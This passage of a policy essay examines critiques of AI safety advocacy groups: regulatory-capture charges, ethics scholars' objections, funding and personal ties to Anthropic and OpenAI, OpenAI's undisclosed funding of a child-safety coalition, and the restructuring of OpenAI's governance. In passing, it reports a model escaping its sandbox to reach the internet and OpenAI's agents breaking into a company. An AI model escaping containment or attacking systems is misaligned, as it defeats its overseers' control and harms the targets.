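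In September 2026, a wave of online criticism followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), by Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston, argued in turn that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of the criticism. Johnston conceded that many safety groups are well funded and deserve the same scepticism as any powerful interest. Knowing who funds each side does not settle whether the danger is real.

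### How safety rules could protect large companies

A more specific accusation is that the groups help the companies they criticise, whatever they intend. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, made a similar charge against advocacy groups, saying that they frighten legislators with doomsday scenarios, take money from philanthropists and established corporations, and often end up protecting incumbent companies. McCune's firm invests in start-ups, so it has a commercial interest in light regulation.

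Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to govern. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies seek strict rules because newcomers cannot afford to follow them. Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $5 million a year. That would be 0.025% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but a quarter of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million. The large company would gain overall if the law drove out rivals who would have taken more than $5 million a year of its profit.

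A legislature can weaken this effect by exempting small companies. If the law applied only above $500 million in revenue, the start-up would pay nothing and no company covered by the law would pay more than 1% of its revenue. California's SB 53 imposes its most extensive duties only on developers above that level. McCune cited the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, as a warning, because more than a thousand community banks have closed since. But the number of American banks had been falling since the mid-1980s, so the law cannot explain all of those closures.

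Economists and political scientists have since widened Stigler's theory to include rules that are too weak. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a paper from a 2024 conference on AI and ethics, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A good law that companies lobbied for is therefore not capture.

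Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, grantmakers and people at American and European think tanks, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most. Wei and colleagues then counted the interviews in which experts identified each one.

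| Means of influence | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer debate towards problems and remedies that suit them |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund researchers or supply their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about their systems or release only flattering ones |
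| Status | 7 | Use their expertise and prestige to win deference |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence the coverage that officials read |

Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to limit competition, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One said that developers had not yet built a successful AI business for regulation to protect, which is no longer true. The other thought that billion-dollar training costs already kept newcomers out. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy. Judging whether they had would require agreement on what the public interest is, but the interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that nearly all of them shared.

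The sample was small, and people from industry might have worried more about excessive rules. The experts' impressions can also be checked against lobbying records. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models, which is close to what Stigler's theory predicts. But that spring OpenAI also pressed European officials to soften the EU's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, although it mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House to override state AI laws. A company that expected these rules to keep out its competitors would have had reason to support them.

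Anthropic fits the accusation better. It said in 2024 that the amended SB 1047 would probably do more good than harm, and it endorsed SB 53 the following year. A former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors bear the same costs. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, before SB 53 made such documents compulsory. But because of its revenue threshold, SB 53 burdened other large companies more than smaller competitors, which makes it a poor way to suppress start-ups.

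Anthropic denied the charge. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) noted that his firm had invested in the company.

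Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives better evidence about motives. Amodei took part in a long discussion of the risks of superintelligence in 2013, eight years before Anthropic existed. Researchers with no company to promote share the fear. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control at 10% or higher. Some of those raising the alarm risked money to do it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who could have lost $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. Alexander is less convincing when he counts Geoffrey Hinton among experts unconnected to big companies, since Hinton worked at Google for a decade before resigning to speak out.

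This is good evidence against the idea of a plot, but sincere people can also produce captured rules. Andreessen's comparison depends on this, because the bootleggers profit from rules that the Baptists sincerely support. The danger is greatest for open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall an open model after release, so a standard that requires continuing control over every copy would favour companies that sell access to closed models, as Anthropic does. According to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), Sacks used that phrase in August 2026 for a proposed self-regulatory body for AI, warning that its voluntary standards could become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage. A revenue threshold would not remove this problem, because small companies often build on open models that much larger companies release.

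### People whom AI already harms

Scholars of AI ethics and civil rights also accuse the safety movement of serving powerful people, but they want more regulation. They point to harms that researchers have already measured. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that an algorithm widely used in American hospitals underestimated how ill Black patients were. The algorithm predicted what patients would cost rather than what care they needed, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients with the same conditions. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from about 18% to 47%.

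The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in 2024. Google had earlier forced Gebru out after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres traced them to twentieth-century eugenics through shared ideas about intelligence and improving humanity. They argued that these ideologies lead people to hope for a technological utopia and fear an apocalypse, and that both the hope and the fear encourage people to build superintelligence before anyone else does.

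*Whose Safety?* (2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, applies the argument to anti-Black racism. It draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he represented all of humanity. On this view, people who define AI safety also decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. The paper quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

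Silva and Oduro tested this view on 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one field. Safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the papers, or from about 35 a year to about 1,290, and overtook ethics. Direct harm to society was mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

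Some of that gap comes from the definitions. The language model could give each paper only one label, and its instructions defined safety as work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, and ethics as work on harms such as discrimination. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore count as ethics, even if its authors cared about safety. The papers' wording is stronger evidence, because the labels did not determine it. Among 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem. However, these figures describe academic research, and advocacy groups may campaign on a wider range of harms.

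The narrow definition has begun to affect what companies must do. Silva notes that most developers' safety frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and have no trigger for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. SB 53 gives such frameworks legal force and sets the threshold for catastrophe at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A hospital algorithm that disadvantages thousands of patients one at a time would not meet that threshold.

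Safety advocates can reply that extinction would kill everyone, including the people these scholars want to protect. That is true, but it does not justify ignoring harms that are already happening. Advocates can also reply that the history of an idea does not show whether it is true. This answers the claim about eugenics better than the claim about priorities, because a small community with similar backgrounds may overlook other dangers even if the risk of extinction is real.

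It is harder to show that concern about extinction takes attention away from present harms. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" public and policy debate that September, as they seem to at least once a year. Experiments have found little sign that people who read about extinction care less about present harms, but legislators have limited time, so one concern could still displace the other in parliaments. Barrett described a New Jersey congresswoman's meeting that same month where residents asked about both data centres and self-improving machines.

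The scholars and the campaigners are closer on policy than their quarrel suggests. Gebru and Torres argued that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose, and urged researchers to build tools for specific tasks instead. PauseAI's demand for a pause also targets general systems.

### Institutions and the pace of change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the groups misunderstand how technology changes society. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species. It treats AI as a "normal" technology, a category that includes inventions as important as electricity and the internet. In their view, new abilities affect society only after organisations have changed how they work, which usually takes much longer than inventing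 the technology.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, developed this into a criticism of both developers and their opponents. They ask whether a person takes seriously AI's transformative potential and, separately, the obstacles between a new ability and its effects. Many chief executives accept the potential but ignore the obstacles because they expect superintelligence to overcome them. According to Kapoor and colleagues, some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption, and so treat slowing the development of AI's abilities as the main way to keep people safe.

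Some critics of the safety groups expect very capable models to remain widely available. If they do, a policy that depends on controlling a few developers will fail when someone else releases a similar model. These critics want governments and other institutions to put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. For example, repairing vulnerable software faster helps against attackers whichever model they use.

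Kapoor and colleagues agree with safety advocates on several points. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, consider aligning models one necessary defence among several, and accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They also study whether AI could automate AI research, the process behind many forecasts of sudden catastrophe. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. But AI can speed up research long before it can automate all of it, and METR found that same month that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

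They disagree just as strongly with people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. In their example from medicine, if clinical trials are the main delay in bringing new drugs to patients, they want regulators to ask how to make testing faster, whereas a defender of the present system might conclude that AI cannot help much.

The blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the dispute with Kapoor and colleagues depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AI systems. If it will, AI could do much of the slow organisational work that they expect to hold it back.

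Their argument also applies better to benefits than to attacks. A hospital has to approve an AI tool, train its staff and change its routines before patients gain anything. An attack needs no such cooperation from its target, as when OpenAI's agents broke into a company in July 2026. Institutions can slow this kind of harm only if they have already built defences, and hospitals, power companies and software firms are likely to build those as slowly as they adopt other new technology. So even people who put resilience first have a reason to want AI development to slow down.

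## Whether the groups are independent of the companies

Many of the people who now press AI developers for more caution helped create those companies. Some still share funders, friends or a household with the people who run them. A group can act as an outside check only if it can criticise a company without losing something it depends on, so the kind and strength of these ties matter.

### Shared beginnings

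The links between the groups and the companies go back to the start of the industry. Campos and Schiff recount that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to Peter Thiel, an investor and the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. DeepMind opened in London in 2010 and was the first company with the stated aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Thiel became its first investor, and Google bought it in 2014.

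OpenAI began partly as a response to that purchase. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had already given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute that year, and in December he joined Altman, Thiel and others in promising OpenAI $1 billion. OpenAI later reported that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The safety researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each later led its safety team.

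In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed in its grant notice that Amodei and Christiano both advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The Amodeis and five others founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in May 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, also invested. So two of the largest donors to AI safety groups became early shareholders in a frontier developer.

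### Whether the warnings sped up AI

Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by interesting people in the subject, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but Yudkowsky did help DeepMind find funding. Warnings that AGI could remake the world also attract ambitious people to it. OpenAI's founders did not want to leave AGI to Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they could be more careful than OpenAI, so each attempt to create a safer developer added a competitor.

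Much of the technology, however, came from people with no such motive. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto trained a large neural network on chips designed for video games and showed how well such networks could recognise images. In 2017 Google researchers working on machine translation published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Both inventions would have been commercially valuable even if no one had written about extinction.

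The $30 million grant is the most disputed. Critics within the movement say it contributed substantially to OpenAI's success and so sped up AI progress. Campos and Schiff report that defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given the foundation more say over safety. At $10 million a year, the grant was about a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017, which is a lot for other donors to replace. But Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, more than 30 times as much, and after that the grant can't have made much difference to OpenAI's pace. The foundation's say over safety lasted longer. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and lost her seat after voting to dismiss Altman.

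Judging by the early history, people who feared AGI probably brought it forward somewhat, and they had a large effect on which companies now lead. There might still have been a race without them. Some in the movement are concerned enough about speeding up AI to have changed their own work. Lightcone Infrastructure, which provides shared facilities for AI safety researchers, closed one of its main programmes in 2023 because its staff could not tell whether they were doing more to make AI safe or to speed it up.

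### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is still the largest funder. It had given $330 million to the field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in late 2025, put Coefficient's spending on "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. The recipients included nonprofits, universities and individual researchers, so advocacy groups received only part of that money. In May 2026 Coefficient said it expected to make about $1 billion in grants that year.

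Dependence on one donor is risky even if that donor never interferes. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had received about $25 million over the years from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found in Redwood's tax filings that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million that year and survived on savings. The filings do not explain the fall, which may reflect only the timing of grants, but a director who has lived through a year like that has good reason to keep a major donor happy. Coefficient has acknowledged that it provides too large a share of the field's funding and has urged other donors to "correct our blind spots".

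Those other donors may be Anthropic's founders and staff. All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated in March 2026 that this would come to $37.8 billion at the company's valuation of $380 billion at the time. At the stock market's November valuation of more than $1 trillion, the pledge would be worth about $100 billion if the founders still own the same fraction of the company. If 1% of that went to AI safety groups, they would receive $1 billion, almost five times the $205 million Coefficient spent in nearly two years.

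The company has separately promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Pillai, in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, valued this gift at $48 billion in October. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the share sales at Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits already preparing to expand. Most of this money may go to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria prevention, which effective altruists have long supported.

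Such gifts would be awkward under Anthropic's safety policy. The February 2026 version recommends that outside bodies review a developer's safety claims, and requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works at the company and led the revision, pointed out that many Anthropic employees have social ties to AI safety circles and could become major donors to potential reviewers. A nonprofit that expects yearly gifts from Anthropic shareholders benefits when the share price rises, even if it owns no shares.

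Groups differ in how they handle money from AI developers and their staff. METR takes no money from AI companies. It told Transformer that it also refuses gifts from their executives and from the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit FAR AI and Yudkowsky's institute had no published policy on gifts from developers' staff.

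Staff also give to political campaigns, though not always on their employer's side. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, July 2026) reported that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a fund that backs candidates who want stricter rules for frontier developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a rival network that wants lighter regulation. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of the employees' total. He said that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

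Anthropic's employees have mostly supported candidates their company also favours. By March 2026, they had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians who support AI safety laws. Pho and Waldron (2026) noted in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI's workers had ended up on the same side as their main competitor. A gift from an OpenAI employee to a group that opposes OpenAI's president is poor evidence that OpenAI controls the group, but a gift from an Anthropic employee is harder to interpret because it could come from personal conviction, loyalty to the company or both.

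### Careers, marriages and access

People move between the companies, the groups and the foundations that fund them. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers, and it has also hired from Coefficient and other funders linked to effective altruism. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy from 2019 until he left for Anthropic in autumn 2025. He showed his essay about the move to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

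After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and then became head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of OpenAI, treats the appointment as a public relations move and notes that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. But Christiano knows more than most outsiders about how to test a frontier model. Barring everyone with his kind of history from overseeing developers would exclude many of the people who understand them best.

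Personal relationships also link the same institutions. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Christiano is married to a woman who was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient in late 2025. Transformer wrote that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco area without close friends, colleagues or partners at a frontier developer. The people it interviewed generally believed that everyone involved handled these relationships in good faith. Even so, criticising a friend's work in public is harder than criticising a stranger's, and rules about donations would not remove that difficulty.

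Groups can also depend on companies for access to models, which money cannot replace. METR has deliberately widened its sources of funding, which now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, but it still needs developers' permission to test unreleased models and could lose that permission after a very damaging report. Groups that work from public documents, such as the Midas Project, do not face this risk, but they cannot find out much that a company has chosen to hide.

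### A coalition funded by OpenAI

In early 2026 OpenAI went further and set up its own advocacy group. In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of AI chatbots. Common Sense Media had sponsored the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed it. Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, then proposed a similar ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a competing one.

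On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) called it "the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the nation". It would have made companies identify young users, banned advertising aimed at children and required yearly independent audits. KQED asked each side what it stood to gain (*OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, legislators and parents. Common Sense Media's Steyer said he would use whatever strategy got protections for children into law. State senator Steve Padilla, who had written an earlier chatbot law, objected that the measure would go into the state constitution, making it very hard for legislators to revise.

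The day before the announcement, three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the campaign and was the committee's only funder. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026) summarises the San Francisco Standard's reporting on how the coalition recruited its members. In February the campaign sent child-safety groups emails that described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of an attached flyer, where the law required it. By March the emails asked groups to endorse general principles instead, and the fine-print mention of OpenAI was gone. The coalition's website did not mention OpenAI either.

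Two of the 14 organisations listed as members resigned when they learned that OpenAI was paying. A third organisation learned of OpenAI's role from the Standard's reporter. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, said the website fitted the "classic definition of astroturfing", which means disguising a company's campaign as a popular movement. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had declined to join after discovering the connection. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Golin thought parents, advocates and health professionals, not OpenAI, should set the rules for children's use of AI.

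Some coverage treated the coalition as independent of OpenAI. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises a report on NBC's San Francisco station that described OpenAI as "joining forces with" the group, though OpenAI had paid for it.

Other advocates had already organised against the measure. After Common Sense Media met opponents of the measure in February, the sponsors put the ballot campaign on hold and turned to the legislature. On 17 March, the day the coalition launched publicly, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, announced that it and other groups had asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. They argued that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric crises among teenagers.

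On 10 September Newsom signed a different law, SB 1119, which limits the time that minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies could face legal liability if they fail to act. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who had written the bill that Newsom vetoed, co-wrote SB 1119. OpenAI supported it, and O’Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, presented it as building on the company's work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The law therefore leaves room for liability, which was one of the critics' main concerns. The coalition may have made OpenAI more willing to accept such a law, but these events don't show that it made the law stronger.

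Anthropic also pays for political advocacy. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that it gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Anthropic announced its gift, so candidates and voters could take it into account, whereas some of the coalition's own members did not know about OpenAI's. But disclosure does not make Public First an independent check on Anthropic. Public First may press other developers hard, but the gift gives it a reason to be gentler with Anthropic.

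### Groups with little money

PauseAI has none of these advantages or temptations. In mid-2026 its leaders appealed for donations, saying it had run on less than $600,000 since 2023 and had enough money to last until October. Coefficient's AI programme spent about that much every two days in 2024 and 2025. PauseAI had used its budget to build groups in more than 15 countries and help organise a London march of about 300 people. It asked for $300,000 a year to survive, or about $1 million to grow.

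A group this poor can say what it likes about any developer, but it still depends on donors. PauseAI addressed its appeal to people who already worried about AI, many of whom have friends at the companies. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal doesn't prove that motive, because Coefficient could also think that protests do little good, as some people with no ties to Anthropic do.

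Members' fees would give a group more freedom, but replacing one foundation takes a great many members. At $50 a year each, PauseAI would need 6,000 paying members to raise the $300,000. Its French branch, the first to support itself, has a little over 100. The Future of Life Institute instead received a large gift from Vitalik Buterin in 2021, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. That was enough for it to do without money from Coefficient or the companies for years, though it still has a tie to Anthropic through Tallinn's stake in the company.

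Even groups that take no money from developers have to answer suspicions about who funds them. In 2025, during its legal battle with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, looking for evidence that he was funding its critics. Both said he was not.

### Whether the ties soften criticism

A conflict of interest exists when somebody's money, career or friendships could distort their judgement, whether or not they do. Most of the evidence about AI safety groups concerns conflicts of interest rather than actual bias. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, for example, found no sign that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants, but also found nothing in place to prevent it.

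SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, has one of the clearest conflicts of interest. Tallinn is its main funder, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and it has no published policy on such conflicts. Anthropic consistently comes first in its ratings, which may reflect these ties or better practices than its rivals have. SaferAI has been willing to criticise Anthropic, cutting its score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and then to the equivalent of 1.7, but a grader with no ties to the company might have cut it further.

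Other groups have publicly criticised their allies. In October 2026, safety advocates opposed a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, and METR's finding that Anthropic was speeding up reflected badly on the company. Transformer has also been critical of its own backers. In articles that questioned the influence of AI safety donors, it disclosed that Coefficient is its main funder and that Longview Philanthropy, another such donor, has given money to its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell accepts no money from frontier developers and currently none from their employees.

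Other news organisations have ties to OpenAI. The company has paid for new local newsrooms at Axios. The Wall Street Journal, whose owner licenses articles to OpenAI, reported the $10 million pledge to the children's coalition. The San Francisco Standard exposed the coalition even though its main backer, Michael Moritz, was formerly at Sequoia, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

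These examples are evidence against the idea that money or friendship keeps groups silent, but weaker evidence against the possibility that donors fund groups that already agree with them. Suppose 20 groups apply for funding. Ten want to cooperate with Anthropic and ten want to shut it down. A donor who works there funds eight of the cooperative groups and two of the hostile ones. Nobody has changed their mind or held anything back, but cooperative groups make up 80% of the funded groups and only half of the applicants. Reading what the funded groups publish would not reveal this, because each of them would be sincere.

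Medicine has enough data to measure how research paid for by companies differs from other research. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed research on drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. They found that studies paid for by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Nobody has done the same for AI safety groups, which are few and publish in many different forms.

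A comparable study would need a public record of each group's donors, its leaders' shareholdings and former employers, and any of their close relatives who work at a developer. Researchers could then collect similar lapses by different companies, such as late safety reports, and count how often each group criticised them. For example, groups without ties to Anthropic might criticise 60% of OpenAI's lapses and 50% of Anthropic's, while groups with ties criticise 60% of OpenAI's and 30% of Anthropic's. Anthropic's lapses may be milder, which could explain the 10-point gap among the untied groups. The extra 20 points among the tied groups would suggest that they go easier on Anthropic.

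Even that result could have an innocent cause, since people who already admire Anthropic are more likely to form ties with it. As Anthropic's employees sell their shares and give the money away, groups will receive their first large gifts at different times, so researchers could check whether each group's criticism of the company falls afterwards. They could compare these groups with ones that refuse such gifts, like METR. To detect the quieter process, researchers would also need foundations to release the applications they rejected, because a group that closed for lack of money has left no criticism to count.

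## What outside pressure has changed inside companies

An advocacy group's independence benefits the public only if its criticism changes what developers do. Since 2023, outsiders have asked AI companies for changes ranging from a halt in training to settings that let parents limit a child's chatbot use. Companies gave way on some of these demands and ignored others. When they gave way, an advocacy group was seldom the only source of pressure.

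### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The institute wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose one if the companies refused. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

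No major developer announced a pause. In May Google said it was already training Gemini, which it later reported had beaten GPT-4 on most standard tests. In July Musk launched xAI to compete with the companies he had asked to pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he was describing the company's existing plans rather than agreeing to a pause. He said it to correct an early draft of the letter, which had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5.

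The institute could not penalise a company for refusing to pause, and a company that paused alone would have fallen behind its competitors. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), still thinks a pause "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for alignment research, but the signatories also wanted time to write rules, which people can do before the models those rules apply to exist.

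In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and disclosure, none of which required them to slow development.

### OpenAI's restructuring

The clearest reversal by a frontier developer came in a dispute over who should control OpenAI. The company started as a nonprofit and set up a business in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit kept control of the business and capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could make at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. By 2024 investors wanted ordinary shares. That October they put in $6.6 billion on terms that let them ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

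OpenAI published its plan that December to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares and run charitable programmes but no longer control the business.

Musk had already sued, and Encode filed a brief supporting his request for an order to block the change. A federal judge refused the order in March 2025 but offered an early trial. In April twelve former OpenAI employees offered the court their own brief, arguing that the company had used the nonprofit's control to recruit people like them. That month a coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits and labour groups asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. In an open letter called *Not for Private Gain*, former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton,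 also asked Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to keep the nonprofit in charge.

Unlike the others, Bonta and Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, could go to court to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Both supervise charities in their states, and OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware. On 5 May 2025, about two weeks after the open letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

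The two officials agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose a revised restructuring, which OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make decisions about safety and security. A committee of the foundation can order the company to take precautions or stop it from releasing a model. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but is only an observer on the company's board. The foundation also had a year to find at least two directors who did not also serve on the company's board.

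OpenAI gave up very little financially. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut a $30 billion commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025, but SoftBank paid in full. The foundation lost its claim to profits above the investors' caps and received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. This leaves the foundation better off unless OpenAI becomes so valuable that investors would have reached their caps, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

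The main burden on OpenAI was a continuing restraint on its managers, and how much it limits them depends on whether the foundation uses its powers. Only two of the foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board, which is exactly the minimum, and Paul Christiano joined the foundation only about a month before the deadline. The other nine have to restrain a company that they also direct. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after a model broke out of its sandbox, a sealed test environment, and reached the internet. The safety committee can order precautions like this, but managers can also pause training on their own, so the pause is not evidence that the conditions work.

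This campaign has come closer than any other to constraining how a frontier developer is run, but campaigners can claim only part of the credit. Both attorneys general were already looking into the plan before the April letters, and Musk, a rich competitor, was challenging OpenAI in court. The officials might have set the same conditions without any campaign. Still, OpenAI dropped a published plan when it faced officials who could block it, and campaigners had given those officials legal arguments and testimony from former insiders.

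### Grades and broken promises

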